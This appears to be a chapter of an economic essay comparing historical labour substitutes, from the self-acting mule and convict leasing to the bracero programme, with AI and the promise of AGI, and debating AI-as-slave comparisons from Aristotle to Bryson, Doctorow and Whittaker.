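In the 1820s skilled men spun much of Britain's cotton on the mule, a machine that stretched and twisted hundreds of threads at once. The spinner pushed its heavy carriage back after each stretch and wound the yarn evenly, which took strength and practice. He also hired and paid piecers, assistants who mended broken threads. Mills that used mules could not run without spinners, who were well paid and often went on strike.

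Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the factory system, wrote in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) that during a strike in the mill towns east of Manchester, several owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts to build a spinning mule that needed no spinner. Roberts patented a self-acting mule in 1825 and a better one in 1830. Ure wrote that it let mills discharge most of the men and keep adolescents and children, and concluded that once capital made use of science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". Marx quoted Ure in *Capital* and wrote that the inventions made since 1830 solely to give capital "weapons against the revolts of the working-class" would fill a whole history.

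If Ure's story is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence of the owners' purpose, because they went to an inventor during a strike and told him what they wanted. But they wanted an actual machine rather than a rumour of one, and presumably also hoped to save on wages.

The self-acting mule did not make the spinners docile. The economic historian William Lazonick found in a 1979 article that skilled men kept much of their position. They became "minders" of the new machines, continued to recruit, supervise and pay the piecers, and defended their own pay through strong unions and agreed lists of piece rates. The machine had taken over much of the manual skill, but mills still needed someone to keep the piecers working, and it suited many employers to leave that to the minders. Ure's account was in effect an automation narrative, and Marx, his fiercest critic, believed most of it.

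### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers were easier to replace. Many of them relied on threshing, beating grain from its husks with a flail, which could provide up to half of their winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. The machines spread quickly after 1810, and farmers often ran them with women and boys.

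The Swing riots began among labourers in Kent in August 1830 and were named after "Captain Swing", the fictitious leader whose name was signed on the rioters' threatening letters. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

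Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also used soil type, which affected adoption but had nothing to do with the labourers' mood. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and in Britain wheat grew better on light soil than on heavy clay. Parishes with light soil had more machines and, from 1830, more riots, although they had not been more unruly before. By this method, each recorded machine led to about six and a half extra riots. That figure is hard to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots, but the advertisements missed most machines. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had an advertisement for one, so each recorded machine probably represents several unrecorded ones.

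The labourers with the fewest alternatives seem to have been the most violent, whereas premise 3 of the discipline argument implies that they should have been the quietest. In parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where a labourer could leave for a factory, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, as Hirschman's account of exit and voice would predict. This comparison is weaker than the one based on soil, because parishes near towns differed in other ways. The labourers had also already lost their winter work, so the threat of dismissal had little hold over them. Where machines had spread, 7.6 per cent of labourers were out of work in winter, against 5.5 per cent elsewhere.

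The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The riots may still have slowed mechanisation. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines*, from 2017, reported that farmers adopted machines more slowly for decades in areas where people had rioted, but the published article does not repeat this finding. Wiltshire, one of the centres of the riots, is also the county where Marx described farmers bringing in more machinery in the 1850s.

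### Machine tools and the machinist

After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate the lathes and milling machines that shape metal. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the movements for the machine to repeat. In numerical control, an engineer or programmer wrote the instructions away from the machine. Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers favoured numerical control partly because it took decisions about the work and its pace away from the shop floor.

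There was also a technical reason. The US Air Force wanted aircraft parts whose shapes were very hard to cut by hand, and it paid for much of the development. Noble accepted that the military mattered, but he thought its preference for central control and that of the managers reinforced each other. Several organisations chose the technology for several reasons, so the evidence about its purpose is mixed.

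According to Noble, managers had hoped to run the machines with cheap labour but were disappointed. Programs contained errors and tools wore out, and an experienced worker had to notice before the machine ruined an expensive part. As with the mule, employers got a useful machine but still needed skilled workers to tend it.

### Which labour counts as unfree

Sezer (2024), in *Convicts and Comrades*, defines coerced or unfree labour as work that people do under duress or threats, including slavery, serfdom, debt slavery, prison labour and labour camps. When studying bargaining, it helps to ask whether people could refuse the work or leave it.

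| Workers | Could they refuse the work? | Could they leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people | No | No |
| Leased convicts | No | Not before the sentence ended |
| Indentured workers in the Caribbean | In law, though recruiters deceived some of them | Not before the contract ended, on pain of a fine or prison |
| British employees before 1875 | Yes | Not before the contract ended, on pain of prison |
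| Mexican farm workers in the US, 1942–1964 | Yes | They could go home, but not freely change employer |

Slavery, convict labour and this kind of indenture count as unfree labour here. British employees could choose a master but were not free to walk out on one, and the Mexican farm workers were closer still to ordinary employees. People who take a bad job for fear of hunger, or keep one for fear of being replaced by a chatbot, are not unfree in this sense, because the law doesn't hold them there.

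An employer who can use unfree workers has an alternative to hiring free workers, and its cost doesn't depend on what the unfree workers could earn elsewhere. This raises m, the value of that alternative in the wage formula.

### Convicts in Tennessee's mines

The constitutional amendment that abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 made an exception for people convicted of crimes. Southern states jailed large numbers of Black people, many of them for vagrancy and other petty offences, and rented them to private companies. In Georgia, fifteen years after the Civil War, Black people were imprisoned at more than twelve times the rate of white people.

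According to Facing South's *Miners' Insurrections / Convict Labor* (1974), Tennessee began leasing out prisoners in 1866, when a Nashville furniture company built workshops in the grounds of the state prison and paid the state 43 cents a day for each man. The prisoners burned the workshops down a year later. The state soon moved most of its convicts to coal and iron mines, where they competed with free miners.

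The mining companies also saw convict labour as a way to control free miners. Daily Kos, a political blog, quotes A. S. Colyar, an executive of the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company, as calling convicts "an effective club to hold over the heads of free laborers", and says that companies used the threat of convict labour whenever miners tried to organise. The quotation is second-hand, but in it an employer says that he uses substitute labour for discipline, whatever else he uses it for. No critic has produced as plain a statement from an AI company.

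In July 1891 armed miners at Coal Creek, in east Tennessee, revolted and surrounded the stockades where companies kept the convicts they leased to make labour cheap. On 20 July, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History*, the militia guarding a stockade near Briceville surrendered. The miners put convicts on trains out of the valley. When the legislature declined to end the leases, the miners came back in the autumn, burned stockades and freed convicts. State troops crushed the revolt in 1892, but Tennessee let its lease expire a few years later. By then, guarding the convicts had become expensive for the state.

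Sezer's study suggests that Coal Creek was an extreme case of a common response to convict labour. It compared Southern counties by how much convict labour they used, relying on the location and size of prisons that states had built before convict labour began. A 10 per cent increase in the share of convict labour led to 9.5 per cent more local union assemblies and 16 per cent more strikes between 1886 and 1905. Wage growth slowed in counties without unions, while the change in counties with active unions was not statistically significant. This resembles Byambasuren's result for robots in eastern Germany. The difference between counties may partly reflect workers forming unions where they already had more power.

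According to Facing South, the labour movement usually opposed convict labour as unfair competition, not as an injustice to prisoners. Sezer thinks white workers' organising against Black convict labour may have deepened racial divisions.

### Prison factories and the price of a barrel

Leasing was mostly a Southern system, and at its height in 1886 it covered only about a fifth of American prisoners. Most other prisoners who worked did so inside prisons, often in workshops making shoes, clothes, furniture or barrels for sale. Poyker (2019), in *Economic Consequences of the U.S. Convict Labor System*, estimated how these goods affected free workers' pay across the country. The estimates therefore measure the effect of competition from prison factories, not the effect of a mine owner being able to replace his miners with convicts.

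In 1886 prison labour cost on average 19 per cent as much as free labour in the same industry and state. Poyker calculated each county's exposure to prison-made goods from its mix of industries and the cost of transport from each prison, and used the capacity of prisons that predated convict-labour laws to isolate the effect. The introduction of convict labour slowed manufacturing wage growth by 0.5 percentage points a year between 1880 and 1900, a loss of roughly a tenth over the twenty years. Women's wages fell 3.8 times as much as men's, because prisons concentrated on clothes and shoes, which women mostly made.

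In 1882 the state prison at Joliet, Illinois, began to make the rough barrels that meat-packers used. Between 1885 and 1895 the average yearly pay of Chicago coopers who made meat barrels fell from $613 to $432, a drop of 30 per cent. The pay of coopers who made beer barrels, which needed more skill and which the prison did not make, fell 8.6 per cent. Competition from the prison depressed wages as far away as Milwaukee and Kansas City.

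The meat-barrel makers' employers lost sales to cheaper barrels, and several shops closed, without anyone having to threaten the workers. This loss is much larger than any that studies have attributed to the threat of a machine, but it came from a substitute that was producing goods by the thousand.

Competing firms also looked for ways to do without workers. In industries that competed with prison-made goods, highly exposed counties registered about twice the usual number of patents, and their firms used more capital per worker. Cheap unfree labour thus sped up mechanisation among the firms that could not use it.

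### Indentured workers in the Caribbean

Britain abolished slavery in its Caribbean colonies in 1834, but made most freed people keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. After that they could bargain, and many left the sugar estates or asked for higher wages. Planters responded by importing indentured workers, mainly from India, under contracts that made it a crime to stop work. More than 400,000 Indians went to the British Caribbean before the system ended in 1917, over half of them to British Guiana, now Guyana.

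Two strikes in British Guiana suggest how indentured immigration weakened freed workers' bargaining power. In 1842 planters tried to impose lower pay and stricter rules, but gave way after the freed workers stopped work. In 1848 the planters cut wages by about a quarter, and the workers struck again but lost. By then there were thousands of immigrants on the estates, and those under contract risked prison if they joined the strike.

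The planters were also poorer in 1848. Britain had begun to remove the duties that protected colonial sugar in 1846, the price had dropped, and some estates were close to bankruptcy. Poorer employers will hold out for a lower wage whether or not they have indentured workers. The immigrants probably helped to break the second strike, but two strikes are too few to tell how much.

### Prison for leaving a job

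Under the Master and Servant laws, British employers could have workers prosecuted and imprisoned for up to three months for leaving before their contract expired, being absent without permission or disobeying. There were roughly 10,000 prosecutions a year in England and Wales between 1857 and 1875, when Parliament repealed the penalties.

Convict labour in Tennessee gave employers a better alternative to hiring free miners, whereas the threat of prison made it riskier for workers to leave their employers. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, found that prosecutions rose when demand for textiles, iron or coal rose, which is when workers had most to gain by leaving for a better offer. After 1875, wages rose more in counties that had prosecuted more workers.

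Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues repeated the analysis for the Institute for Replication in 2024. They could reproduce the original tables, but the results survived only half of their additional checks. The results weakened, for instance, when the replicators compared these prosecutions with those for other offences, so the link between booms and prosecutions is less secure than it first looked. Stanziani points out in *Bondage* that by 1875 Parliament had also repealed criminal penalties for union activity, after which collective bargaining grew. Unions may have had most to gain from that repeal in counties with many prosecutions.

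Master and Servant law is the closest of these cases to Maria's situation after she read the news about software, because in both, only the worker's own alternative got worse. But unlike Maria, a worker who doubted that the magistrate would enforce the law could soon find out.

### Farm wages after the Bracero programme

The bracero programme involved both unfree or half-free labour and machines. From 1942 the United States allowed employers to hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, on temporary contracts, usually lasting six weeks to six months. Farmers eventually hired almost half a million a year. The government ended the programme on 31 December 1964, mainly to raise wages and employment among American farm workers.

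Officials soon announced that the change had worked. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) describes a 1966 Senate report that cited rising farm wages in California, Arizona and Texas as proof. The same report recorded similar rises in dozens of states that the change had not affected.

Clemens and colleagues compared states using records of how many braceros had worked in each. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers. If farmers had been unable to adjust, losing the braceros should have raised wages by about 12 per cent in a typical one of these states. If they could adjust only by buying more of the equipment they already used, wages should have risen by about 3 per cent. The data rule out both. After 1964 wages grew at much the same rate in states that had used many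 braceros and states that had used few, and faster in states that had used none. Farmers did not hire noticeably more Americans either.

Farmers replaced the braceros with machines where they could. Tomato harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled what each worker could pick, but few growers had wanted them. As soon as the braceros left, California's growers adopted the harvesters quickly, while growers in Ohio, which had lost no braceros, did not. Farmers mostly grew less of the crops that no machine could pick, such as lettuce and strawberries. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* found that inventors responded with a sharp increase in patents for the crops that had lost the most workers. Farm owners still ended up worse off, which suggests that they would have preferred to keep hiring braceros.

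The idle harvester is the closest thing in this history to an automation threat that nobody had carried out. In the model that Clemens and colleagues used, as long as some farms pick by hand and others by machine, the wage stays at the level where the two methods cost the same. If workers become scarce, farms switch more land to machine picking and pay stays the same. The machine therefore caps the wage, even on farms that don't own one. This fits the version of bargaining theory in which a machine matters only once the employer would really switch to it. Removing cheaper human competitors did little for American workers because farms could use machines instead.

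Clemens and colleagues also considered whether "the mere threat" of braceros could have held down wages in states that never hired any, because farmers there could point to braceros working elsewhere. If so, the end of the programme would have raised wages there too, and a comparison between states would have missed the effect. They replied that the threat should have been more believable in states that had at least a few braceros, yet leaving out the states with none did not change their results. That is a reasonable answer, though it would fail if farm workers everywhere had been equally afraid.

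### Substitutes that exist and substitutes that employers promise

Mill owners, mining companies and tomato growers all had substitutes for their workers that were already available. This gave them a kind of power that a forecast doesn't, because a forecast can only change what workers expect. Convicts, like a chatbot that is already running, could keep the company earning during a strike.

Workers could also judge a substitute they could see. Minders learned within a few years that the self-acting mule still needed them, and the union could bargain on that basis. Nobody can inspect a system that a company has only announced, so an employer can bluff more easily than Colyar could, because his miners could count the convicts. American employers' threats to close plants are a closer parallel to such announcements, because most of the employers who made them had not closed their plants when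 Bronfenbrenner counted.

A promise of automation is also harder to attack. English farm labourers in 1830 could smash a threshing machine and the miners at Briceville could empty a stockade, but workers cannot physically destroy a chief executive's forecast. But a promise gives workers time to respond. Hyundai's union demanded a say over robots before any had reached the assembly line, while it could still stop production. The farm labourers acted only after their winter work had gone.

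The historical losses are therefore a poor guide to how much the promise of AGI affects pay. Chicago's coopers lost 30 per cent of their pay because a prison was selling barrels, and no comparable figure exists for workers who had only heard that a prison might start selling them. But translators and customer-service staff are closer to the coopers' position than to Maria's, because AI that does part of their job is already on sale.

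## Comparisons of AI with slavery and the plantation

Employers used the convicts in Tennessee's mines and the indentured workers in British Guiana, who could not quit, against workers who could. Critics of AI often describe software in the language of slavery. Some say that AI is a slave, and others that people will have to compete with it as free labourers once competed with slaves. Others trace the computer back to methods of controlling enslaved people on plantations, or point to the badly paid people who work behind supposedly automatic systems. These comparisons can be right or wrong independently of one another, and some affect what someone like Maria can ask for much more than others do.

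### The machine as a slave

In *Politics*, Aristotle called the slave "a living possession" and a kind of instrument. He compared a ship's rudder, a lifeless instrument of the pilot, with the look-out man, a living one. If a shuttle could weave by itself, he wrote, master craftsmen would not want servants, "nor masters slaves". Aristotle was explaining why masters needed slaves, though modern writers like to quote the passage as an early forecast of automation. He went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature, and he did not discuss what would happen to the weavers if shuttles worked by themselves.

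The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, Czech for forced labour, in *R.U.R.*, a play first performed in 1921. In the play, a factory makes workers out of synthetic flesh, and they rise against their masters. According to the World Economic Forum's *Are we expecting automation to give us modern day slaves?*, an American advert of the 1950s promised that slavery would return by 1965 and that "We'll all have personal slaves again", but reassured readers that these slaves would be robots.

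The critic Charles Mudede (2024) complained in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?* that films about robot revolts leave out both slavery and wages. The rebels are usually household servants or weapons, and the audience fears for its soul. Machines that cut an employer's labour costs rarely appear, and the only exception he names is Alex Rivera's *Sleep Dealer* (2008). Čapek's play *R.U.R.* had included both slavery and wages. In it, workers smash the robots that have taken their jobs, and people give the robots guns to use against the workers.

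In a July 2026 column on Pluralistic, Doctorow bases the comparison on how bosses may treat a worker. An employee expects some consideration for her health, her feelings and her need to go to the toilet. Nobody owes a machine any of this, and its owner can curse it or kick it. Doctorow argues that slaves are the only people whom others have been free to treat this way, and concludes that AI companies are selling bosses the fantasy of a world without people "except for slaves". *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (Portella 2026) summarises a similar idea that the philosopher Gilbert Simondon had decades earlier, that we fear robots because we only know how to see machines as mechanised slaves.

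Doctorow may be right about what some buyers enjoy, although he quotes none of them. If he is, that would help explain why a manager wants AI even when it saves little money, much as Kalecki thought business leaders valued discipline above profits. But whether Maria's employer thinks of the software as a slave or a dishwasher makes no difference to how well he can do without her if they can't agree on pay.

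### Bryson, Doctorow and the rights of robots

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, accepted the comparison in order to argue against the idea that robots might be persons. In the 1990s she had worked on a humanoid robot that did not function, and colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. By slaves she meant "servants you own", and she thought having servants was good as long as nobody was dehumanised.

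Bryson argued that a robot can be a servant without being a person because people choose its goals. It can't be frustrated unless they give it goals it cannot reach, and it can't mind frustration unless they program it to. She concluded that builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners have no obligations. She added that a robot's memory should be backed up elsewhere, so that nobody in a fire would hesitate to save a person instead of the robot.

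Bryson worried most about who takes the blame. Her example was an unstaffed railway station. When a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or order a taxi to the airport. If companies could treat the machine as responsible, they would have even less reason to put a person there. The same reasoning applies to an employer who says the software decided to dismiss somebody.

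Bryson told Eric Molinsky, in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of his podcast, that she regretted the title because, after the history of slavery, people can only hear "slaves" as human beings whom somebody owns. Readers thought she was saying that robots could be human and that we should treat them badly anyway.

Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, objected in the same episode that defenders of slavery had also said that their slaves were not human and not intelligent. Molinsky replied that robots really aren't human. Hampton then made a better objection, that people who treat a thing like a slave will pick up the habits of slaveholders, whatever the thing feels. He offered no test of this claim about owners, but one could, for instance, compare how managers speak to their staff before and after they start giving orders to software.

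Philosophers disagree about whether machines will always lack moral standing. David Gunkel rejects proposals like Bryson's as "Slavery 2.0" in a chapter whose abstract is reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). He points out that the Romans already placed slaves somewhere between a person and a thing. Steve Petersen thinks engineers could create artificial people with the same ethical standing as ours. Some philosophers conclude that making such beings do our chores would be slavery, but Petersen argues it could be acceptable if their makers designed them to want the work.

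Bryson replied in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would have obligations. That rule is harder to follow for AGI than for a robot vacuum cleaner. If only something that feels can do some jobs, such as comforting the dying, no company could build a machine that did every job and was owed nothing. Nobody yet knows whether any job requires feeling.

Doctorow also opposes personhood for machines, but he thinks the industry is selling the image of the slave. He argues that a campaign for robot rights implies that chatbots are persons, and that persons whose owners owe them nothing are slaves, so the campaign helps salesmen, intentionally or not. He concedes that giving rights to animals and rivers has often made people treat each other better. But he thinks the kind of personhood lawmakers have given corporations has been a catastrophe for people, and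 he expects personhood for AI to have a similar effect.

Doctorow's argument has an economic weakness. Robots with enforceable rights to rest, refuse work or receive pay would be expensive substitutes for staff. In the wage formula, the machine's value to the firm would fall and workers' pay would rise. A campaign for robot rights therefore helps salesmen only if it convinces buyers that chatbots resemble people but fails to win the chatbots any rights. He does not name a sale that came about this way.

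Bryson overlooked a different group, paid household workers. She expected the first household robots to replace "expensive human help", such as tutors, minders and personal assistants, and counted this as a benefit without discussing what the minders would earn afterwards.

### Competing with a slave

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had discussed this sixty years earlier. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised in 1954), he called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whatever feelings it might or might not have. He reasoned that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept the economic conditions of slaves.

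Wiener's comparison therefore holds even though machines do not suffer. In an earlier passage, which Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints, he himself wrote that mechanical labour lacks the demoralising effects of human cruelty but has most of the economic properties of slave labour. He added, "The key word of this statement is competition."

A more serious objection is that wage workers can quit. Take the worker who produces 100 a day and could get 40 elsewhere. If a machine now does her job equally well for 20, her employer will not pay her more than 20, but she can leave and get 40, which an enslaved person could not do. Wiener's conclusion therefore does not follow when a machine takes over one kind of job.

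But the worker's 40 depends on what other employers would pay her. If machines also do those jobs for 20, she has to fall back on savings, benefits or whatever work machines still can't do. The law still allows her to leave, but she gains much less by leaving, because AGI would compete with her in most of the jobs she might move to. Wiener's argument was too strong for the threshing machine or the self-acting mule, but it fits AGI much better than any machine he saw.

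The history of unfree labour gives some idea of how far AI might lower wages. American prison labour cost about a fifth as much as free labour, yet the pay of Chicago's meat-barrel coopers fell by only 30 per cent. Prisons could make only so many barrels, and coopers could take up other trades. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a program if it has the chips and electricity, and a program that does most jobs would leave workers fewer trades to move into.

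Workers would also be competing with the price of AI, which may be far above the cost of running it. In the sales pitch Doctorow describes, the boss keeps half of a dismissed worker's salary and the AI company gets the other half. At that price, a worker could keep her job by accepting half her pay. The AI company would be much like a slaveholder who hired out slaves for as much as customers would pay. If several AI companies undercut one another, the price would fall towards the running cost, and her pay would fall with it.

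Wiener expected the result to be a depression that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". In 1949 he wrote an article for the New York Times, which did not publish it at the time. According to a later report in the newspaper, reposted by the website Beyond THC, he predicted that routine factory workers would not be worth hiring "at any price". American unemployment stayed below 8 per cent throughout the 1950s and 1960s. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* finds that factory and union jobs did disappear but mass unemployment did not follow. Wiener had thought much less about the new jobs people would move to than about the jobs machines would take.

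He also acted on his forecast. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union. In the letter, published on libcom.org as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he explained that a leading industrial company had asked him whether it should start making automatic control devices. He knew how to build a cheap computer that would read instruments and drive machinery, and thought it would lead to "the factory without employees". He guessed that this would cause a crisis within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war made labour scarce.

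Wiener had refused to advise the company, but he knew that somebody else soon would, so he offered the union his help for free. The union could take part in producing the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served labour, or it could try to suppress the idea, and he would support either choice. He did not want to help in "selling labor down the river", a phrase that comes from the American slave trade.

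Wiener's letter was as alarming about automation as any chief executive's forecast, but he sent it to the people best able to act on it. The next year the union signed a five-year contract with General Motors that guaranteed regular pay rises and acknowledged that these depended on technological progress. The contract can't be credited to the letter, but it shows that a strong union whose president had received such a forecast still asked for more. Its members' jobs were less secure than the contract suggested, and machines were not the only reason. Mudede cites the historian Thomas Sugrue's finding that Detroit's carmakers had already begun, in the late 1940s, to move production to places with cheaper labour and weaker unions.

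Wiener kept the passage about slave labour in the revised edition of his book, but added that he had since spoken at two large meetings of managers. Many of the managers seemed to him to understand the danger, and he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic".

### From the plantation to the calculating engine

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation that runs the messaging app Signal, argues that management methods used to control enslaved people passed from plantations into factories, and then into the design of the computer. She focuses on Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed two mechanical computers in the nineteenth century and wrote *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), a guide to running factories.

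Whittaker's *Origin Stories* begins with the records that owners and overseers in the West Indies kept of how many people a task needed, how fast they worked, and how much each produced in a day and with what tools. These records let an owner in London manage an estate he never saw and avoid thinking about the violence that produced the figures. Babbage advised factory owners to collect the same kinds of data and designed an early time clock, the "tell-tale", to show whether a man had been at his post.

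Keeping such records requires breaking the work into tasks. An employer who has defined each task can set a standard for it, see who falls short and rearrange the tasks to get more out of people. Whittaker therefore treats the division of labour as partly a means of surveillance, since it lets the manager see the whole process while each worker sees only a fragment.

Dividing the work also lowers its cost, an idea later writers called the Babbage principle. An eight-hour job might need a skilled worker at $20 an hour for two hours and somebody who would accept $10 an hour for the other six. An employer who gives the whole job to the skilled worker pays $160, while one who splits it pays $40 for the skilled part and $60 for the rest, or $100. Whittaker notes that Babbage's definition of skill is circular, because he measured a worker's skill by the wage it commanded. The employer who decides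 how to divide the work therefore also decides, to some extent, who counts as skilled.

The calculating engines came out of the same thinking. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables with too few mathematicians. After reading Adam Smith on the division of labour, he organised the work in three levels. A handful of mathematicians chose the methods, a second group turned them into instructions, and sixty to eighty clerks followed the instructions. Many of the clerks were hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic customers in the Revolution.

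Babbage designed his first machine, the Difference Engine, to do the clerks' work. For the second, the Analytical Engine, he borrowed punched cards from the Jacquard loom, which used them to weave patterns. The Italian scientist Luigi Menabrea thought the Analytical Engine could also replace the second level of de Prony's staff. Babbage never finished either machine, but his design for the Analytical Engine had a memory, a processor and a program, as modern computers do.

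Whittaker has good evidence for the later steps. Babbage discussed de Prony's tables and the Jacquard cards, and he wrote that dividing labour into simple processes suggests the machines that could carry them out. For the step from the plantation, she relies instead on similarities between Babbage's list of useful data and plantation records, and she quotes the historian Thomas Holt on the "striking resemblance" between industrial discipline and the slave plantation. She also reports that plantation manuals and ready-made account books circulated among British businessmen, so factory owners could have learned from planters.

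None of this shows that Babbage drew on plantation methods. Whittaker herself says only that he may have carried them over "knowingly or not". Apart from a campaign remark that he abhorred slavery, the clearest sign she finds of his interest in it is his citation of an article on the foreign slave trade that appeared in December 1835, three years after his factory book. Smith's example of divided labour was pin-making, not sugar. Whittaker also calls the engines' printing mechanism a way of watching their operators, but Babbage had a more obvious reason to want it, which was to avoid the errors that clerks and typesetters made when copying tables by hand.

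Whittaker relies most on the historian Caitlin Rosenthal, whose *Accounting for Slavery* (2018) showed that planters in the West Indies and the American South kept sophisticated accounts. They experimented on the people they enslaved, moving them from crop to crop and planning their meals and lodgings to raise output. This refuted an older view that plantations were too backward to matter in the history of management. Yet a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Rosenthal's warning that "this is not an origins story." She found no simple path from the planters' ledgers to the modern spreadsheet, and thought business people in different places had developed new data practices independently.

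Rosenthal had also looked for a direct link from slave management to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". In 2013, five years before her book came out, she told the Harvard Business Review that it was still unclear whether there was one. Family background is poor evidence for or against a link. Henry Gantt, Taylor's associate and the inventor of the Gantt chart, came from a slaveholding family in Maryland, but the Cato Institute's review cites another scholar, Paul Rhode, who replied that Taylor's own family were abolitionists.

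Others doubt that planters were trying to manage in the modern sense. An article on Mises Wire, published by another libertarian institute, describes plantation ledgers as property records that owners kept to track where their slaves were and what condition they were in. This may be true of many ledgers, but it does not explain the experiments that Rosenthal found. Libertarians have a reason to separate slavery from capitalism, just as critics of capitalism have a reason to link the two.

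One of Rosenthal's findings makes the transfer harder to believe. *Compte rendu de C. Rosenthal, 'Accounting for Slavery'* reports that she argues planters could keep such detailed records because enslaved people could not leave, whereas factories in the northern United States constantly had to replace workers who left. If so, the planters' methods would have needed considerable changes to suit people who could quit. Whittaker accepts that the two systems differed profoundly, writing that there is "no easy equivalence" between factory work and plantation slavery, which rested on terror and on treating Black people as commodities.

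The Babbage principle weakens a worker's position when she negotiates her pay, because an employer who has split a skilled job into simple parts can replace whoever does each part more cheaply and quickly. This would be true even if nobody had ever kept a plantation ledger, and the ancestry of the time clock makes no difference to her bargaining position. Babbage knew that machines affected bargaining as well. He told workers that strikes only gave employers a stronger reason to invent replacements for them, a lesson Ure drew from the self-acting mule three years later. Babbage's version reads very like a warning not to strike.

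### The people behind the machine

Wiener thought that machines would take over routine judgement, but did not expect them to create a great deal of new work that requires it. In *The Fetish of Autonomy*, the geographer Richard Kirk describes the people who label images, grade chatbots' answers and remove violent or pornographic material so that AI systems can learn. They find the work through companies such as Scale AI, Appen and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and many live in Kenya, the Philippines, India, Venezuela or Brazil. Kirk cites Time magazine's report that Sama, a contractor in Kenya, paid workers as little as $1.32 an hour to read descriptions of murder and sexual abuse for OpenAI.

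Doctorow adds that "AI" often stands for "Absent Indians", call-centre staff whom customers take for software. He also claims that remote workers often drive robotaxis. Waymo, the largest American operator, says that its remote staff answer the cars' questions and do not steer. Taylor had already described plenty of cases of "fauxtomation", so the general point doesn't depend on the taxis. But Kirk goes too far when he writes that current AI works only through the exploitation of labour. AI companies now also pay programmers, doctors and lawyers well to write and mark training examples, and they have AI systems grade each other.

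The low-paid workers are not slaves. They can refuse tasks and leave without legal punishment, though they may have few other options. Kirk's comparison with colonial trade and export factories is closer. Their bargaining position is weak for ordinary reasons. Platforms use ratings to allocate work, so workers who complain risk getting less of it, and people who work alone for a contractor may never meet a colleague. Customers who believe a machine is doing the job will not press for better pay for the workers. Even so, in May 2023 more than 150 people who had moderated content or trained AI for companies including Facebook and OpenAI met in Nairobi and voted to form a union.

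Hidden workers also affect pay in richer countries. Suppose Maria's employer tells her that AI can now answer half of her calls, when in fact a contractor's staff abroad would answer most of those calls for a few dollars an hour. He is misleading her about the AI, but he could still carry out his threat tomorrow, so she would be wrong to dismiss it just because she had heard that the software was poor.

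She would also misjudge how to respond. An employer can lower the price of software as fast as technology allows, but the staff abroad have rent to pay and can ask for more. Their pay limits how cheaply he can replace her, so a pay rise in Nairobi or Manila would strengthen her position too. She can't support their demands, or ask her union to, if she thinks she is competing with a machine.

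## Whether the promise must be false or the harm intended

When Maria's employer passes off a contractor's staff as software, his claim about AI is false, but the threat to her job is real. Critics of the AI industry often confuse the claim with the threat. They call AGI hype and also argue that it weakens workers, as if it could do so only by deceiving them. Many suppose, as premise 4 does, that the people who promise AGI want workers to be weaker. But workers might ask for less even if the promise were true and the people making it had no wish to weaken them.

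### Whether AI can do the jobs

Luka concluded in June 2025 that beliefs about AI were driving job cuts more than actual advances in AI were. Part of her evidence was the largest experiment then available on programmers using AI, which took place at three companies. Those who used it completed 26 per cent more tasks a week on average, but the researchers found no relationship between using AI and finishing projects. The tool they tested mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Coding agents, which write, run and correct whole programs on instruction, were just coming into wide use when Luka wrote. As of the end of 2026, the best of them often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

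AI companies use these agents themselves. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, wrote that AI had produced all his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of the company, according to Fortune (2026). In June The Decoder reported Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code going into its products, up from a few per cent before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although it was unclear how much more useful work this represented. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits from such figures. Still, anyone who says that AI can't do programmers' work now has to mean the rest of the job, such as deciding what to build and answering for it when it fails.

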